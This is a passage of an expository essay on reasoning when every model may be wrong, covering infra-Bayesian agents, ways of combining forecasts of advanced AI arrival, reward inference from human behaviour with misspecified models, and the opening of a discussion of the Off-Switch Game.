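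He therefore defines a *robust* Nash equilibrium, in which players start from the correct conjecture and every action they use remains best after the penalty. Such equilibria exist if the distance measure is continuous, and all of them are self-confirming in the new sense. More informative feedback reduces the number of possible equilibrium patterns. Greater aversion to uncertainty does not always increase that number, although it does in the earlier theory when players can observe their payoffs.

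### Infra-Bayesianism

Learning agents face the same problem when realizability fails, meaning that none of their hypotheses is exactly true. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for this case. The online mathematics reference nLab describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) based on imprecise probability.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis might require every second coin toss to land heads and leave the others unconstrained. The agent evaluates each plan by its worst case within the set. It can also put ordinary probabilities on several such hypotheses and average the plan's worst cases across them.

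The theory also removes the agent's incentive to avoid information, which arose in the example of the two coin tosses, by changing how the agent updates. An infra-Bayesian agent attaches a constant to each distribution. When it makes an observation, it keeps the part of each distribution that agrees with the observation and increases that distribution's constant by the expected reward from the possibilities that did not occur.

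The earlier bet on the second toss wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Suppose the second toss either always copies the first or always reverses it. A plan to take the bet regardless of the first toss has an expected value of $2.50 in both cases. The first toss then lands heads.

| Choice after the first toss lands heads | If the second toss copies | If it reverses | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
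| Bet, ordinary updating | 15 | −10 | −10 |
| Decline, ordinary updating | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet, infra-Bayesian updating | 0.5 × 15 − 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × (−10) + 7.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Decline, infra-Bayesian updating | −5 | 7.5 | −5 |

The constants −5 and 7.5 are half of what the bet would have returned if the first toss had landed tails. Including them makes the agent keep to its original plan, so it has no reason to avoid seeing the first toss. But its choice then depends on what would have happened in a case that did not arise. Elga objected to a similar dependence in his argument about the two bets.

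*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the first working agent of this kind, built for simple problems in which each round is separate. When every hypothesis was a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

In one experiment, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms of a slot machine. It knew only that the first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second paid out with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change every round. It always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. Its *regret*, the shortfall from the best choice, is at most 0.3 per round, while always choosing the first arm risks a regret of up to 0.5. The Bayesian agents it was compared with had priors concentrated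 on extreme cases. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

They also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave a second, transparent box alone. When the opaque box can hold $10 and the transparent one holds $1, taking only the opaque box is better if the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn.

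The most informative experiment involved a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent considered the worse of the two cases, risky or not. Both agents used ordinary probabilities for which arm was the 0.7 arm.

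| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the dangerous setting, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused. In the mostly safe setting, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Accounting for rare catastrophes does not close this gap, because the regrets imply that always pulling the trapped arm adds about 960 to regret over a run, which raises the average by only about 10 when 1 per cent of worlds are risky.

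The trap experiment did not test what happens when every hypothesis is wrong. Both agents had the safe and the risky worlds on their lists, and the Bayesian failed because its prior was wrong. Like other maxmin rules, infra-Bayesianism protects an agent only against possibilities that its hypotheses allow. It makes it easier to include a true hypothesis, because a partial description can be true when no complete one is available. But a description loose enough to be true may be too loose to guide action, and the experiments do not show how to find one that is both true and useful. Aryal and colleagues add that the agent handles only finite outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, that it cannot yet plan over several steps, and that its guarantees allow regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

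## Combining forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

Forecasters who estimate when advanced AI will arrive have several models to choose from and no past arrivals to test them on. They also disagree about what counts as arrival. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The group's own forecasts use three milestones:

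- An *automated coder* is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* makes the company's human researchers obsolete too.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast known as *biological anchors*. It estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the world, and when developers will be able to afford it. Nobody knew how much computation was needed, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the total performed by animal brains over evolution. Epoch AI puts the range of these guesses at 10²⁴ to 10⁵² operations. Cotra weighted the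 guesses by plausibility and got a median date of about 2052.

That now looks roughly twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the error to an input that all the anchors shared rather than to their weights, since the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. Cotra expected *effective computation*, which counts both the amount of computing and how efficiently developers use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the gap came from improvements in training methods, which Cotra had estimated mainly from one paper on image recognition. She had said she spent the least time on this part of the model.

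Suppose advanced AI needed 10¹² times as much effective computation as developers had in 2020. Developers would reach that level in 22 years at the expected growth rate and in 12 years at the actual one. Raising the requirement tenfold would add only one or two years. Averaging over the anchors therefore accounted for uncertainty about the requirement, but not for the larger uncertainty about growth. When John Crox put Epoch AI's updated growth figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

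### Weighting whole models

Epoch AI's review, which dates from before these corrections, averaged five complete models. Its staff supplied the weights.

| Model | Basis | Chance of arrival by 2050 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computation needed and available | 47% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Years of AI research without success | 11% | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Past jumps in economic growth | 8% | 0.16 |
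| Insights | Rate of important discoveries | 8% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | When a brain could be simulated | 25% | 0.03 |

The weighted average gave a 27 per cent chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2050, with a median date of 2089. Individual weights varied widely. One staff member put 0.83 on biological anchors, which implies a chance of about 41 per cent by 2050, and another put 0.42, which implies about 26 per cent.

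Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, then rescaled the answers to add up to 1. This step discards any probability that none of the models is accurate. Someone who gave each of the five models a 10 per cent chance would end up with weights of 20 per cent, and the weights would leave out their 50 per cent chance that all five are wrong.

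The review listed judgement-based forecasts separately. Together they gave a 57 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2050 and a median arrival date of 2045. Some of these forecasters had already used the models. For instance, Cotra's later personal forecast of 2040 started from her own anchors model, so averaging the two lists would have counted that model twice.

### Averaging probabilities or log odds

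Epoch AI combined the model-based forecasts by averaging their probabilities and the judgement-based forecasts by averaging their odds. It warned that the combined model-based forecast depended even more on the averaging method than on the weights.

In an invented example, three models give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 that advanced AI will arrive by some date, and the forecaster weights them equally. Equal weights are often hard to improve on, even when there are data for estimating weights. *Linear pooling* averages the probabilities. *Log-odds pooling* converts each probability p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), averages the results and converts the average back to a probability.

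| Method | Chance of arrival by the date |
|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.33 |
| Log-odds pooling | 0.29 |
| Linear pooling, with 0.2 reserved for an unlisted model | 0.27 to 0.47 |

Linear pooling is the right calculation if the weights are the probabilities that each model is correct. It also limits how far one overconfident model can move the result. If the lowest forecast were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the linear average would fall only to 0.30, but the log-odds average would fall to 0.08. A single forecast of zero would make the log-odds average zero. So log-odds pooling suits a group of well-calibrated people answering the same question, where an extreme answer probably reflects real knowledge.

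The two methods also differ when the period is divided. Suppose the first model splits its 0.6 into 0.4 for the first half and 0.2 for the second, the second model splits its 0.3 into 0.1 and 0.2, and the third splits its 0.1 equally. Linear pooling gives 0.18 and 0.15, which add up to the 0.33 it gives for the whole period. Log-odds pooling gives 0.14 and 0.13, which add up to 0.27, although it gives 0.29 for the whole period. A forecaster who needs a whole distribution of dates will find the linear method easier to keep consistent.

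Log-odds pooling has the advantage that, when everyone interprets new evidence in the same way, the result is the same whether the forecaster pools or updates first. Suppose the evidence is three times as likely if AI will arrive by the date as if it will not. With log-odds pooling, both orders give 0.55. With linear pooling, pooling first gives 0.60 and updating first gives 0.54. The two linear results agree if the forecaster also updates the weights, since the model that gave 0.6 made the evidence more probable than the others did. But this requires treating each weight as the probability that a model is true, which is doubtful when every model is wrong.

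The range in the last row comes from letting the unlisted model's probability be anything from 0 to 1, as epsilon-contamination does with its free share. The listed models contribute 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.27, and the unlisted one adds between 0 and 0.2. The range is useful when a decision has a known threshold. A precaution worth taking above 0.25 is worth taking anywhere in the range, but if the threshold is 0.4, the forecaster has to think harder about what the listed models may have missed.

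### From a model's output to a final forecast

The AI Futures Project publishes its model's output and its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which they adjust that output using their judgement. The August 2026 figures below are from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Forecast | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, April 2025: median for a superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
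| Lifland, December 2025: median for an automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025: 90 per cent chance of an automated coder | By 2062 | By 2085 |
| Lifland, January 2026: median for top-expert-dominating AI | Mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026: automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026: automated coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

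(A superhuman coder is a slightly stronger version of an automated coder.)

Lifland moved his coding forecasts later because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because it does not treat shortages of training data as a separate obstacle. He moved the top-expert forecast earlier because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

Halstead said the model's probabilities felt too confident. His adjustment has nearly the same effect as reserving 11 to 14 per cent for an unlisted model in which an automated coder arrives after 2035. He and Lifland both assumed that unknown factors would, on balance, delay coding automation. A forecaster who reserves probability for "something else" without assuming that it favours earlier or later arrival would widen the forecast at both ends.

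Daniel Kokotajlo, the third forecaster, has stayed closer to the model's forecasts. In December 2025 he mostly deferred to the model, despite a strong intuition that an automated coder was less than five years away. In August 2026 he moved the model's median one month earlier.

### How much depends on structure

The December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model. AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to modelling better how much AI speeds up AI research before full automation, and says that remodelling changed its views more than new evidence did. With Kokotajlo's settings, the shift was smaller, from 2027 to 2029.

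The previous model accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model's code and objected more to the shape of the curves than to particular estimates.

One version of the model extrapolated the *time horizon*, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, here 80 per cent, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters gave about 40 per cent probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes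 infinite in under four years whatever its current length, even if that is a nanosecond.

Another 40 per cent or so went to an "exponential" curve. But the simulation then sped up every curve to allow for AI helping with research, so this one grew faster than exponentially too. titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards and found that it implied AI progress was 66 per cent faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by 3 to 30 per cent.

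The code for a second version of the model used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement, although the model appeared to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The chosen dates differed substantially from the fitted ones, which the code did not use.

titotal then drew six curves that could each be said to fit METR's data, given a plausible reason for discounting some of the points. The columns show when each curve reaches the horizons that two of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Lifland, thought a superhuman coder would need.

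| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 per cent less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The *AI 2027* curve, including AI's help with research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
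| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the criticisms and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but they defended their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that a model limited to factors with good data will leave out important ones. They also thought accelerating growth was plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They said that even without that acceleration, their model gave a probability above 10 per cent for superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They considered it the least bad model available. Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI later moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

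titotal was right that the data could not choose between the curves, and that putting 40 per cent on one of them required a better argument. Later results favour the faster curves, though. The horizon was 15 minutes when the forecasters made their model and reached three hours in April 2026. That is 3.6 doublings in about a year, compared with one every seven months in METR's long-run trend. It does not settle which of the faster curves is right, and they give dates up to three years apart.

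### Scoring forecasts before arrival

Stacking needs many scored outcomes, but advanced AI arrives only once. Scoring each year in which it fails to arrive would reward whichever model gives the latest dates. If one model puts the yearly chance at 0.2 and another at 0.05, stacking gives all the weight to the second after a single year without advanced AI and keeps it there until the year AI arrives. Bayes' rule also shifts weight to the second model, but more slowly, multiplying the odds in its favour by about 1.7 over three such years.

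Forecasters therefore look for quantities that they can score now. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compares three of them:

- The time horizon is the easiest to measure, but it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs. Lifland and Jurkovic's thresholds of 10 years and 1.5 months are 6.3 doublings apart, or nearly four years at METR's long-run rate.
- Revenue is also measurable, but it depends on much besides ability, such as how much computing a company devotes to serving customers.
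- *Coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, has a clearer value at full automation, but its present value is uncertain. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low.

A good score on any of these measures supports a forecast of that measure, but it does not show that the forecaster has correctly linked the measure to the arrival of advanced AI.

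Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of such forecasts, including his own.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 per cent success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
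| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts were higher than most. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

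These results are a reason to give more weight to people who expected fast progress, but perhaps less than the number of misses suggests. Todd attributes many of his misses to a single uncertainty. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast a value halfway between the fast and slow trends. The fast trend continued, and these forecasts were too low on several measures. Because the misses share a cause, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

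The choice of measure also matters. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, so scoring them on the economy would not have exposed their errors about AI's abilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65 per cent as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, which they later revised to 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

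### Why related models are not independent votes

Averaging several forecasts reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. If n forecasts have errors of the same size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then

variance of the average's error = variance of one forecast's error × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

Suppose each of three forecasts has a typical error of five years. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 2.9 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of 4.7 years, hardly better than a single forecast.

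Many timeline models are related in this way. Davidson's model and GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, both use Cotra's method of estimating the computation requirement. AI Futures Project replaced that estimate with extrapolated test results but kept the projection of growing computation. An error in projected growth could affect all of them. Adding another such model to an average is much like adding a duplicate candidate to a list.

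Agreement between related models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose three forecasters start at a probability of 0.5 and each reaches 0.6 using independent evidence. Each has multiplied the odds by 1.5, so the combined odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 0.77. If all three used the same evidence, the combined probability is still 0.6.

This problem came up in August 2026, when AI Futures Project began combining separate forecasts based on coding uplift, revenue and the time horizon into a weighted mixture. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of an automated coder at about May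 2028.

Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, because he chose the inputs before seeing the results. However, the three methods only estimate how capable an automated coder must be. The same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same assumptions about computation, staff and automated research. The update also acknowledges that its authors may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

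### The November 2026 update

The group's forecast dates had already been moving earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a much larger change in November mainly to a METR report. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7.

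The model had failed a predictive check. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the fastest in the group, its probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent. The estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have fitted the model much better.

Lifland and colleagues responded partly by extrapolating simpler trends. A straight-line projection of *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, gave a superhuman AI researcher by July or September 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggested mid-2028.

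They also kept the existing model but discarded every simulated history that did not match the 1.7 estimate. Among the remaining histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This is ordinary Bayesian updating within a model that had just performed badly. The remaining histories were few and unusual, and AI in them typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The February date depends on whether those other features are right too. The date moved later when the group also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May. They looked for structural errors that might explain the surprise but reached no firm conclusion.

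All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50 per cent chance of one before 2029. The authors put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Lifland and Halstead had adjusted their forecasts for unknown factors, but in this case the adjustments were in the wrong direction, because progress was faster than expected.

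The new forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone planning for what will happen has to account for that possibility. If the chance of arrival is 0.5 without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown that would prevent arrival is 0.2, the overall chance of arrival is 0.4.

### Acting on a broad distribution

The reason to plan around a broad distribution is that very different dates can each deserve preparation. In December 2025, Lifland gave an automated coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50 per cent chance by mid-2032 and a 10 per cent chance of arriving after 2085. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $20 million if the automated coder arrives by mid-2027. The precaution is worth taking because its expected saving is $2 million, but someone who planned only for the median date would skip it. They might also reject a project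 that would produce results in 2035, although Lifland's distribution gives it a substantial chance of finishing before the automated coder arrives. titotal likewise recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI progress.

One objection to a broad distribution is that it can hide evidence. Astral Codex Ten describes a "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", in which people argue that because a forecast might be wrong, they can keep believing that nothing unusual will happen. But a forecast can be wrong in either direction, and Cotra's predicted too late a date. Her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that now seem most likely.

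A combined forecast can also be broad because it includes models that now deserve less weight. Epoch AI's combined model forecast put the 90 per cent point at the year 3022, largely because some of its models put much of their probability on later centuries. Anyone still using that average at the end of 2026 would have a very broad distribution that ignored several years of rapid progress.

A distribution that covers most of the century is hard to prove wrong. Lifland's range for an automated coder would have been compatible with almost any arrival date, so he could learn little about his model from the actual date. The same model's prediction for the current speed-up was narrow enough that it failed within three months. A forecaster can therefore keep a broad distribution for arrival, make precise predictions about the next few months, and revise the distribution when those predictions fail.

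## Averaging over guesses at what a person wants

Unlike a forecaster, who will eventually find out when advanced AI arrived, a machine that tries to learn what a person wants can never observe the answer, because it observes only what the person does. Steinhardt and Evans stress this difficulty in an essay on *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer goals from behaviour.

In the Bayesian version, the candidates are *reward hypotheses*, which are guesses at the function that says how much a person values each outcome. A reward hypothesis predicts nothing by itself, so the machine also needs a model of how people act on what they want. A common one assumes that people usually choose well, and that their worse mistakes are rarer:

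probability of a choice ∝ e^(β × the value of that choice under the hypothesis)

When β is 0, people choose at random, and when it is very large, they almost always choose the best option. The machine uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior probability of each hypothesis, then takes the action with the highest average reward, weighting each hypothesis by its probability.

Suppose β is 2 and the machine considers two hypotheses. In one, the person values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and in the other these values are reversed. Someone who prefers tea picks it 88 per cent of the time. If the machine starts with equal weights and sees the person pick tea once, the tea hypothesis gets a posterior probability of 0.88. Serving tea has an average reward of 0.88 and serving coffee 0.12, so the machine serves tea.

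A machine that maximises the weighted average of its candidate reward functions behaves exactly like one that is certain this average is the true reward function. Its uncertainty changes what it does only when it could learn more before acting.

The average also depends on how each hypothesis's rewards are scaled. Multiplying a hypothesis's rewards by ten and dividing β by ten leaves its predictions about behaviour unchanged, but the hypothesis then counts ten times as much in the average. Bobu and colleagues, who built the household robot described earlier, remove this redundancy by fixing the overall size of the weights in every hypothesis.

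### A robot that misreads a correction

In one task, a robot arm carries a cup to a table but holds it at the wrong angle, and a person has to turn it upright. The robot represents the cup's distance from the table but not its angle.

Turning the cup also moves the arm up or down a little. An ordinary Bayesian learner treats this movement as evidence about height. Suppose a small downward movement is three times as likely from someone who wants the cup low as from someone who does not care. Three such corrections would raise the odds that she wants it low from even to 27 to 1, although she only wanted to avoid a spill. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, describes a person who pushes the arm away from her body and finds that it moves closer to the table instead. The paper points out that existing methods infer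 which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

Their remedy is to infer β along with the reward. A high β fits best if some hypothesis explains the person's behaviour well, and a β near 0 fits best if none does. When β is near 0, every choice is almost equally likely whatever the person wants, so the behaviour barely favours any hypothesis and the posterior stays close to the prior. This is similar to using a learning rate below 1, except that the robot infers from the behaviour how much to learn from it.

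Inferring both quantities exactly is too slow for a robot that has to respond while someone is pushing it, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Measure the push and how it changes the features the robot knows about.
2. Compute the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount.
3. Estimate β as k ÷ (2λ × (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest push²)), where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the cost of effort.
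4. Convert β into a probability that the known features explain the correction, using pushes recorded from 12 people whose intentions the researchers knew.
5. Update the reward weights as usual if this probability is high, and by less if it is low.

The method assumes that people do not waste effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1, and a push of size 3 would have been enough. A push of size 3.1 then gives a β of 5.7, while a push of size 5 gives 0.22, which suggests the person was trying to change something else.

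### The user study

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on another 12 people in a two-by-two design, varying whether the robot estimated β or kept it fixed, and whether the robot knew about the feature the person had to correct. In two of the four tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot knew about the relevant feature in one task but not in the other.

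The researchers measured regret, here the difference between the features of the robot's path and those of the path the person was trying to teach. They also measured the total distance the robot's reward weights moved during learning, because this is larger when the weights swing back and forth.

| Measure | Robot knew the feature | Robot did not know the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower when the robot estimated β (p = 0.001) |
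| Distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Across all four tasks, the method significantly affected regret (F(1,187) = 7.8, p = 0.0058), and this effect depended significantly on whether the robot knew the feature (F(1,187) = 6.77, p = 0.0101). The method had a larger effect on the distance travelled (F(1,187) = 76.43, p < 0.0001).

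In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β. The paper reports F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046, though that F statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. Estimating β made no significant difference to participants' ratings of how well the robot completed the task (p = 0.348) or understood what they wanted (p = 0.46).

These results support only a limited claim, because the robot avoided learning something false but did not learn to keep the cup upright. The study also had only 12 participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told everyone what to teach.

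### When a known feature stands in for a missing one

Low confidence is a good warning only if the wrong hypotheses fit badly. In a separate case study, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their own bodies. The robot's hypotheses covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but not distance from people. From one starting position, no hypothesis explained the demonstrations, and the robot's confidence was appropriately low.

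From another starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop. From these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the participants were protecting the laptop. If someone later moved the laptop, a robot relying on this inference might carry hot coffee right past the person. Other participants took a path that did not avoid the laptop, and their demonstrations left the robot's confidence low. When the robot used all 12 demonstrations together, the laptop hypothesis was still slightly ahead, but the robot was less confident than when the correct hypothesis was among its candidates.

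Bobu and colleagues regard this as the most serious limitation of their method. It gets worse as the list of hypotheses grows, because a long list will usually contain a hypothesis that explains any single demonstration. The robot then needs many varied demonstrations before every wrong hypothesis fails to explain at least one.

### Wrong rewards or a wrong model of people

A person's behaviour can also look inexplicable when the right reward is among the candidates. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot's features included the cup's distance from the table. By that measure, the best path lowers the cup to the table at once and keeps it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt, and the robot identified the right hypothesis only after combining all 12 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge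 that their method cannot distinguish a missing reward from a wrong model of how people act.

Steinhardt and Evans describe several ways in which the second kind of error leads to wrong conclusions about values. One is misjudging what a person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a machine that assumes they knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk.

Another example is procrastination. Alice cares about finishing a paper, has nine days to write it, and leaves it until the last day. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a machine that assumes people act rationally apart from random mistakes. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, so after six days the machine assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about it. When she finally wrote it, the machine attributed the whole sequence to random mistakes, and its estimate returned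 to roughly where it had started. A second machine, which allowed for people giving too much weight to immediate costs, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

Better predictions do not necessarily correct such errors. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the real goal but has a few small errors elsewhere could easily do worse. Stacking would not help, because it also weights the candidates by how well they predict what people do.

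Which errors are harmless? Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise answer for a machine with unlimited data. They call a model of behaviour robust to an error if the machine still learns a reward function equivalent to the true one. One of their standards of equivalence is that the two functions rank all possible policies, or ways of behaving, in the same order. They prove that this holds exactly when one function can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes:

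- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- moving reward between earlier and later steps in a way that does not affect the comparison between whole policies;
- redistributing reward among the possible results of an action without changing its average.

By this standard, a model is robust to an error only if the error has the same effect on behaviour as changing the person's reward in these ways. The model is robust to a wrong β. If a person's β is 1 and the machine assumes 2, the machine infers rewards half as large as the real ones, which leaves the ranking unchanged. (With limited data, a β that is too high can still make the machine confident too soon.) The model is not robust to Alice's procrastination, because while she waits, the machine ranks leaving the paper unwritten above writing it, which is the opposite of her own ranking.

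Skalse and Abate think that nobody will ever have a fully correct model of human behaviour, except perhaps in narrow settings. If so, the practical task is to find out which errors a given method can tolerate.

### Options the person never considered

A machine can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping and misses a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

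The formula above shows how quickly the robot's error grows. Suppose one hypothesis values the flashy packet at 1 and the cheap one at 0, and the other reverses these values. With β = 2, each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 7.4, so after three purchases they are about 400 to 1. Further purchases make the robot more confident that she prefers the flashy packet, when the opposite is true. If the robot knew that she had seen only one packet, it would learn nothing from her purchases, because she would have bought that packet under either hypothesis.

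Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in small grid worlds and grouped them by how the person's real options overlapped with those the robot assumed. The median loss was zero in every class because the robot's beliefs often did not shift enough to change its behaviour. In the worst class, the person had options that the robot had left out, and the best option was one that only the robot had considered. Losses there could be ten times as large as in classes that met only one of these conditions.

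They also prove that some mistakes cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either set of options, and either set is equally likely to be the real one, then each case in which the mistake does harm is balanced by one in which it helps. This is reassuring only if the mistakes are symmetrical. In another simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at a square labelled as the goal, and the best of these crossed some lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It took her choice as evidence that she preferred the route across the lava, and learned a very inaccurate reward.

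### When uncertainty makes a machine defer

Some researchers hope that uncertainty about rewards will make machines accept correction. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised the argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, a machine can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person decide. If the person knows what she wants, she will stop the plans she dislikes and allow the others, so the machine expects to do at least as well by asking as by either alternative.

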